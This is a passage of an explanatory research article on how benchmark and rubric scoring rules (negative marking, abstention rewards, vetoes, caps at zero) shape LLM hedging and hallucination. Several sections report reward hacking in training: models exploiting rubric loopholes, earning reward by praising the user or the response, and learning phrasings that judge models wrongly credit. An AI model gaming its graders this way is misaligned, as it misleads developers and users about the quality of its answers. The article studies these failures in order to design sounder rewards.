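On ARC, negative and confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. Small score differences affect the ranking a lot on that benchmark, because 25 of the 31 models scored between 94% and 98%. On the harder SuperGPQA, elimination scoring ranked the models fairly similarly to number-right scoring, while answer-until-correct, which lets a model try again, changed the order most. GPT-5.2 ranked 18th of 31 by accuracy but 3rd of 28 under answer-until-correct.

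Some of the changes probably come from models failing to follow the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% on ARC under number-right scoring but exactly zero when it had to give probabilities. Poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain a zero from a model that knew most of the answers.

Answer-until-correct also agreed best with LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the model whose response they prefer. This suggests that the method measures something users value, but doesn't show that the method reduces guessing.

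GPT models rarely abstained under negative marking. They were six of the ten models that abstained least on ARC and MMLU, and six of the eight that abstained least on SuperGPQA. Command-R+, an older open model from Cohere, abstained most on all three benchmarks. Most models abstained more on SuperGPQA than on the other two, which are easier.

The researchers used formula scoring, under which answering every question never lowers the expected score, so the results don't show that the GPT models ignored the penalty. When nobody abstains, formula scoring also ranks candidates exactly as number-right scoring does, which helps explain why the ranking barely moved. To find out whether models respond to the stakes, researchers have to vary the penalty.

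### Do models respond to a larger penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to the SimpleQA questions. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that the share of attempted answers that were right was below the target.

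The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered the score, which gives developers a reason not to use it. With stated penalties, it raised the score at every penalty level, though at zero penalty the researchers used a different version that picked the better of the two answers. Changing the benchmark can therefore change which methods developers adopt, even if the models respond poorly to the stated penalty.

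Smaller models responded much less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Average abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points when the target rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher target should have made the models more cautious. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. Even with that instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 points).

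A model that often abstains may be responding only to a reminder that abstaining is allowed, not to the penalty itself.

Moon also tested whether the models' only problem was estimating their chances of being correct. The prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, gave the target and asked whether to answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly. Some models also gave weight to their own view of the answer, so this test doesn't completely separate poor estimates from a failure to apply the rule.

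These results don't carry over directly to the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did become more cautious. But eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters did little better than Moon's main group. With the extra line, their abstention changed by −0.6 to +4.8 points as the target rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Putting the penalty into training

A penalty in training can change a model's behaviour directly, while a penalty in a prompt relies on the model to work out what to do. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two training rewards for factual questions. The two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer was more than 50% likely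 to be right.

Suppose a model responds to the same question twice, once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". The two-way reward gives both responses −1, which is also the group average, so training favours neither. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so training makes the abstention more likely. If the group also includes a right answer, its +1 raises the average, which can make the abstention less likely.

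Wei and colleagues trained two models on this basis, with and without documents to consult. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on four benchmarks, in that order. The abstention percentage is 100 minus the other two.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
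| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |

The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention and gave the most right answers. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in every row. Without documents, it also gave slightly fewer right answers than the untrained model.

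On average, the extra abstentions were worthwhile under this reward, assuming the two trained versions of each model would otherwise have answered alike. For Llama with documents, the three-way version's abstention rate was 36.7 percentage points higher than the other version's, and its share of correct answers was 7.8 points lower. On that assumption, the abstentions replaced answers that were right only 21% of the time (7.8/36.7). The figure for the other rows is between 12% and 22%, also well below the 50% needed to justify an answer.

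The average includes some weak results. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, Qwen without documents abstained on 91% of questions and still got more wrong (5.3%) than right (3.6%).

How developers teach a model to abstain also affects how many right answers it gives. Wei and colleagues trained another version of Qwen on examples that said "I don't know" to any question it had not answered correctly in 256 attempts. When answering without documents, this version made about as many errors as the three-way version (11% against 13%) but gave only about half as many right answers (10% against 19%).

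A fixed three-way reward can teach a model to stop attempting hard questions early in training, according to *KARL* (2026). When the model rarely gets a question right, most groups that contain an abstention contain only abstentions and wrong answers, so training keeps favouring abstention. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap". The model might have found the right answer if it had kept trying. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, for example, 16 attempts would include at least one right answer 56% of the time.

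A model trained with one penalty learns one level of caution, but a question about a drug dose calls for more caution than a pub quiz question. Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow different targets, where a lower target should make the model answer more often. After training on examples with targets of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3. With four targets in training, it at least answered less often as the target rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

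Even this better version was sensitive to prompt wording. At a target of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made it answer 93% of the time. This result comes from one training method on one small model, and Moon got better results from Qwen2.5 7B. But a developer who trains a model to abstain should test it with differently worded prompts.

### What if the model names several candidates?

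A model that is unsure of a date can give three dates instead of abstaining, as a student might in a written exam. The score for this shotgun answer depends on how the grader classifies it. Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA use a language model to sort each response into "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

The SimpleQA grading prompt, reprinted in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), allows a response to hedge if it includes the full right answer and contains "no incorrect information or contradictions". One of the prompt's examples, quoted in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that gives Malia and Sasha but adds that it would need to double-check counts as correct. So does one that adds their dates of birth, much as an examiner ignores harmless detail. A wrong name would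 be marked incorrect even if the response put "I think" before it.

This works like a contradiction rule, but it leaves some doubt about whether a list such as "1912, 1913 or 1914" makes a false claim or declines to choose. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, clarified the instructions so that graders would consistently treat a list of guesses as "not attempted". A different SimpleQA grading prompt, in *Cortex* (2026), marks an answer incorrect if it is contradictory or adds a false claim.

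Other graders may accept a list of guesses. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the grader to accept a response that "matches, implies or covers" the right answer, and a list of three dates arguably covers the right answer if one of them is correct.

Suppose a model gives those three years a 40%, 35% and 15% chance of being right. These are its expected scores:

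| Response and grade | Accuracy | With a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "1912" alone | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| All three, credited if one is right | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| All three, "incorrect" | 0 | −1 |
| All three, "not attempted" | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't stop this strategy if the grader gives credit for the list. Either of the stricter rules removes the gain. "Not attempted" seems fairer for a list that openly expresses doubt, while "incorrect" suits a response that asserts several incompatible answers as facts.

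A simple program would be the easiest grader to exploit. Moon used one as a check. It gave credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in a reply that didn't open with an abstention, so it would accept a reply that listed all three dates. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the program agreed with carefully checked labels 84% of the time, compared with 97% for a language model using the SimpleQA instructions. Those replies weren't chosen for naming several candidate answers, so the 97% doesn't measure how reliably a language model would catch replies that do.

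### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

All of these penalties depend on the model being able to estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. An overconfident model, like an overconfident candidate, answers when it should abstain. Raising the penalty takes more points off for each of these mistakes but doesn't help the model identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

One response is to reward accurate confidence as well as right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, its expected reward is:

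p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and it is then p². A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and only 0.2 if it claims certainty. Under a reward for correctness alone, it would average 0.6 either way. The researchers report that training with the reward that also scores confidence made stated confidence much more accurate while keeping answers about as accurate, including on kinds of questions not in the training data.

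This reward doesn't discourage guessing, because p² is positive even when the guess is unlikely to be right. But it gives the model a reason to state its confidence honestly, for example as "10% sure", so the user or another program can decide whether to rely on the guess.

Moon tested that kind of outside decision with a program that took each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, corrected it using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the corrected estimate was below the target. At a target of 0.5, the program let through 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. The prompt with the "I abstain" line let through only 7%, and 82% of those were right. Measured against abstaining on everything, the prompt gained only about a quarter as many points as the program.

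However, the program's estimates must be corrected using suitable questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the program let through 29% of answers at a target of 0.75. So many of these were wrong that withholding every answer would have scored higher.

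## Which exam rules carry over to rubric rewards?

Questions in benchmarks such as SimpleQA have one short answer, but a rubric reward scores an open-ended response on many criteria. The response can include extra answers, as in a written exam, so list rules and contradiction rules matter as well as negative marking.

Each of these exam rules has a counterpart in a rubric reward. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, and a response names both that diagnosis and a wrong one:

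| Exam rule | Counterpart in a rubric reward | Points for naming both |
|---|---|---|
| First-n rule | The judge model scores only the first n answers | With n = 1, 5 if the right diagnosis comes first, otherwise 0 |
| Negative marking | A negative criterion deducts points for a stated fault | 5 minus the deduction |
| Cancelling list rule or contradiction rule | A veto removes credit the response would otherwise earn | 0 |
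| "Ignore" note | The judge model disregards certain statements | 5, if the wrong diagnosis is one of them |

### Negative criteria in published rubrics

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the rubric's positive points. If a rubric had criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, a response that met the first and third would score (10 − 8)/15, or about 13%.

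Mahmoud and colleagues found that checks for errors or unwanted content carried 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics they sampled.

Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" items in their rubrics but worded them positively, for example as "The response avoids misinformation". A response earns 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall and 1.0 for meeting an essential criterion. Imagine a rubric with one essential item for naming the right diagnosis and one pitfall item for avoiding a particular wrong one:

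| Response | Points out of 1.9 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis only | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Both diagnoses | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Wrong diagnosis only | 0 | 0 |

A model with a 50% chance of picking the right diagnosis averages 0.50 by naming one. Naming both always scores 0.53, so this rubric slightly favours the shotgun answer. Awarding 0.9 for avoiding a fault ranks responses in the same order as deducting 0.9 for committing it, because the only difference is an extra 0.9 for every response. Likewise, omission credit ranks candidates in the same order as formula scoring.

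### Why subtracting points is weaker than cancelling credit

How large must a deduction be to stop a model from naming both of two rival answers when exactly one is right? Let p be the probability that the likelier answer is right, R the points earned for naming the right answer, and P the points lost for naming the wrong one.

- Naming both always earns R − P.
- Naming only the likelier one earns pR − (1 − p)P on average.

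Naming both is better when:

R − P > pR − (1 − p)P, so R(1 − p) > pP, so P < R(1 − p)/p

With R = 5, P = 2 and p = 0.5, naming both answers earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, while committing to one earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 points on average. The deduction would have to be at least 5 points to remove the advantage of naming both. With a deduction of 2 points, naming both is better whenever p is below 5/7, or about 71%.

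This happens because adding up the points scores each answer separately. An answer with probability q of being right adds qR − (1 − q)P on average, which is positive when q is above P/(R + P). That is the break-even confidence from negative marking, here 2/7 or about 29%. If three rival answers had probabilities of 40%, 35% and 15%, a model would score highest on average by naming the first two. A negative criterion can therefore discourage unlikely answers without making the model choose between likely ones.

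Now apply a cancelling rule, under which naming both answers earns nothing and a single wrong answer also earns nothing:

| Chance that the likelier answer is right | Deduction of 2: name one | Deduction of 2: name both | Cancelling rule: name one | Cancelling rule: name both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

Under the cancelling rule, committing to one answer is better than naming both at every level of confidence. A 5-point deduction for a wrong answer would also reduce the reward for naming both to zero. But a single answer with a 50% chance of being right would then average zero too, so attempting the question would be worth no more than leaving it blank. Cancelling credit removes the gain from hedging without lowering the score for a single wrong answer.

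In a long rubric, deductions also have the weakness that a response can make up for them on other criteria. Suppose one response earns 5 points for naming only the right diagnosis and 4 on other criteria, for a total of 9. A second response earns only 3 points because it names both diagnoses, but adds enough general advice to earn another 10. Training would favour the second response, with its total of 13. Cancelling only its diagnosis points would still leave it ahead with 10, while a veto on the whole response would reduce its total to zero.

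### How published systems cancel credit

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a veto of this broad kind, in which failing one critical criterion can cancel the rewards from all the others. They examined responses with unusually high scores in early training runs and identified two tricks to screen out: praising the user's question at the start, and praising the response itself. In later training, any response flagged for either trick scored zero. They report that this made training more stable, but they don't compare the veto with a deduction for the same tricks.

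Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did compare the two approaches. During training, their system compared the highest-scoring response to a question with a good reference answer. If it found that the response had exploited a loophole in the rubric, it could add a criterion to close that loophole. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric asked only for "a script", so the model wrote a Python program. The new criterion required a broadcast script.

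The researchers enforced such criteria in two ways, by averaging and by a veto. A response that violates one criterion out of ten and meets the rest gets 0.9 under averaging and 0 under the veto. The model trained with the veto did better on all three sets of benchmarks. For example, it scored 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions.

A veto also makes mistakes in the rubric more harmful. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the system's decisions when it had reference answers to help it detect loopholes, but only 67.1% when it didn't. On two of the three sets of benchmarks, the model trained without reference answers did worse than one trained on the original rubrics alone.

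Both vetoes are harsher than an exam's contradiction rule, which usually cancels only the contradicted mark. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a narrower veto for medical rubrics. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids the faults named in a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. Failing one group doesn't affect the points for the others.

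The researchers trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each with a different way of combining the criteria. The table gives two scores for each version. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria written by doctors and kept out of training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
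|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from the judge model | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, but cancelling credit may not be the main reason. A version that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3, about the same as the strict version. Asking the judge model for one score after it had read the whole checklist, which resembles marking an essay by level, also gave about the same result. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. These results are stronger evidence against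 adding up separate criteria than for vetoes.

### Limits on answers and "ignore" notes

A counterpart to the first-n rule is harder to find, because none of these systems counts the rival answers in a response. Huang and colleagues' framework comes closest, with saturation functions that give diminishing rewards for further improvement on one aspect of a response. This limits the gain from a longer list, as a maximum mark does in an exam, but extra answers still carry no penalty.

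A length limit is a poor substitute. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, it made responses 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. A model can also name three rival diagnoses in one short sentence.

A statement that no criterion covers already has no effect on a rubric score, so an explicit "ignore" note is useful only if the rubric includes a veto. For example, a rubric that vetoes a second diagnosis could include a note to the judge model that mentioning a rare disease as something to rule out doesn't count as one.

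*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has something close to a neutral class. Its system for training image generators checks images for known tricks. If it finds one, it removes any positive reward the image earned for appealing to viewers. An image earns nothing extra for avoiding the tricks, whereas avoiding a fault earns 0.9 points under the pitfall items that Gunjal and colleagues used.

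### What a floor at zero does to training

HealthBench's formula gives a negative score when a response loses more points than it earns, but published accounts differ on whether that score is kept. The scoring procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows individual conversations to have negative scores.

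In training, a floor at zero can remove information the model could have learned from. If three responses to the same question total −1, −4 and −9 points, all three score zero. None then beats the group's average, so training can't favour the one with the fewest errors.

Strict all-or-nothing scoring causes a similar problem. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, every response to a question got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

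A floor can also undo a penalty. Suppose the deduction in the earlier example is 10 points instead of 2, the two answers are equally likely to be right, and the response has earned nothing else:

| Response | Average without a floor | Average with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Name neither | 0 | 0 |
| Name one | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Name both | −5 | 0 |

Without the floor, the model does best by naming neither. With the floor, a blind guess is the best choice, however large the deduction, because a response with no other points loses nothing if the guess is wrong. A response that had earned at least 10 points elsewhere would still lose the full 10 for a wrong answer, so the floor mainly protects the weakest responses. In this example, the floor doesn't restore the gain from naming both.

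*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) deliberately lets scores go below zero. Its benchmark has 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. Native speakers wrote the positive criteria before any model answered, and graders then added a penalty for each error they found in an answer. The researchers argue that a wrong answer backed by made-up details is worse than an unhelpful one because it misleads the user.

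They tested four models, and 10 of the 124 answers got negative scores. The lowest was −44.8%, from GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 had the highest average, at 53.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 at 52.6%. Raising negative scores to zero would have added at least 1.4 percentage points to GPT-5.6's average and between 0.7 and 1.4 to Kimi K3's, which could have put GPT-5.6 first.

A veto that set every reward to zero would raise the reward of a response that had scored −44.8%. The image system avoids this by removing only positive rewards.

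### Where a rubric differs from an exam

List rules need a question that states how many answers to give, and a question like "Why does my chest hurt?" doesn't set a number. A developer could add a limit to the question or the rubric, but would have to choose a suitable limit for each question.

Gaps in negative criteria are harder to close. An examiner who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer that isn't in the mark scheme, but a judge model that follows a rubric deducts points only for faults the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading or subtly false. If the rubric covers a fraction s of the wrong answers a model might give, the average deduction for a wrong answer falls from P to sP. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the correct one is worth 5 points. To deter the model from giving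 both, the deduction would have to be 5 points if the rubric covered every wrong answer, but 20 if it covered a quarter of them.

The graders for Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues avoided this problem by reading each answer before writing its penalties. That is practical for 124 answers but not for the huge number of responses in training. A contradiction rule doesn't need a list of wrong answers, because the judge model only has to detect that a response gives two answers that can't both be right.

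But judge models make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several of them with a panel of three stronger models and found that GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4% of its judgements on medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. *MetaRubric* (2026) also describes judge models that give high scores for information a response doesn't contain. These findings concern ordinary criteria, so they don't show how often a judge model would miss a contradiction.

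The wording of a criterion may affect how well a contradiction rule works. Among 53,447 criteria that judge models wrongly credited, the most common error (32.9%) was giving credit when a response met only one part of a multi-part criterion. "Names pneumonia and no other diagnosis" has two parts. It might be safer to split it into a criterion that gives credit for naming pneumonia and a veto for giving more than one main diagnosis.

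Training can exploit these mistakes more thoroughly than exam candidates can. A candidate sits an exam once or twice and rarely learns why an answer earned a mark, while a model in training gets many attempts and the reward reinforces whatever scored well. If a judge model misses 5% of contradictions at random, it will more likely than not miss at least one in a group of 16 contradictory responses. Hedging would still score badly on average, but the misses may not be random. If the judge model regularly misses contradictions phrased in a certain way, training can make that phrasing more common.

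Mahmoud and colleagues saw this general kind of exploitation grow during training. At regular intervals, they looked at the medical criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that the stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Some remedies for exploitation could weaken a veto. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses on a random subset of the criteria. If the veto were left out half the time, naming both of two equally likely answers would earn 2.5 points on average, the same as naming only one. A developer who used both methods would need to apply the veto every time.

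Negative marking loses cautious candidates marks, but risk aversion is less of a problem for language models. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher average reward, which needn't make it risk-averse. A developer can therefore use larger deductions without the same concern about fairness to cautious candidates. A model can still misjudge its chances of being right or learn to abstain too early.

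### Should a doctor lose credit for naming rivals?

The strongest objection to cancelling credit is that a good answer sometimes has to include competing possibilities. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain makes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Leaving out a heart attack because a strained muscle is more likely could be dangerous. A rule that gave zero to any response with two diagnoses would train a model to hide uncertainty the patient needs to know about.

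The solution is to ask for a committed answer and its alternatives separately. A question could say: "Give the single most likely diagnosis. Then list up to three alternatives, from most to least likely, and explain how to rule out each one." Different rules can then apply to each part:

- If the response gives two main diagnoses, neither earns credit.
- The alternatives don't contradict the main diagnosis, because the response presents them as less likely.
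- The judge model ignores any alternatives after the third.

Suppose the right diagnosis earns 5 points as the main answer and 1 point as an alternative. A model assigns three conditions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. If it lists all three with the likeliest as its main answer, it earns 5 × 0.5 + 1 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 2.9 points on average. If it makes the second likeliest its main answer, it earns 5 × 0.3 + 1 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 2.1. The scoring therefore rewards the model for naming all three, but also for putting the one it considers likeliest first.

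The rubric shouldn't base credit only on how likely a condition is, since a rare but dangerous condition may deserve a mention ahead of a common harmless one. It could award separate points for identifying conditions that need to be ruled out urgently, and cancel credit only for contradictory advice. "This is probably a strained muscle, but go to hospital now in case it is a heart attack" names two conditions but gives one clear instruction. A response that told the patient both to go to hospital now and to wait until tomorrow would lose the credit for its advice.

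Other tasks call for broad answers. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the 4B model trained with grouped criteria and failure clauses scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the one trained with a weighted sum. A developer who trains one model for both kinds of task would need to decide for each question whether to cancel credit.

### Testing the rules on shotgun answers

Li and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both compare additive rewards with stricter ones, but neither measures how often a model names rival answers or whether cancelling credit makes it do so less. A direct test would need questions with one known answer and several plausible wrong ones. Researchers could train four copies of the same model with the same rubric and judge model, changing only the penalty for giving more than one main answer: no penalty, a loss of 2 points out of 5, a loss of all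 5, or cancelled credit.

The derivation predicts that with a deduction of 2 points, the model should tend to name both rival answers when it is less than 71% sure of the likelier one, and commit to one otherwise. With cancelled credit, it should commit to one at every level of confidence. Researchers would also need to check how often the judge model missed a second answer, and ask experts who hadn't seen the rubric whether the responses left out alternatives the user needed.

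Before training, a developer can run a check that takes less compute. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, but barely changed the reward (−0.3) when the same criteria were in all-or-nothing groups. A developer could similarly add a wrong rival diagnosis to a correct answer. If the reward falls by less than the credit for the right diagnosis, a model that gives the two diagnoses equal probability would still gain by naming both.
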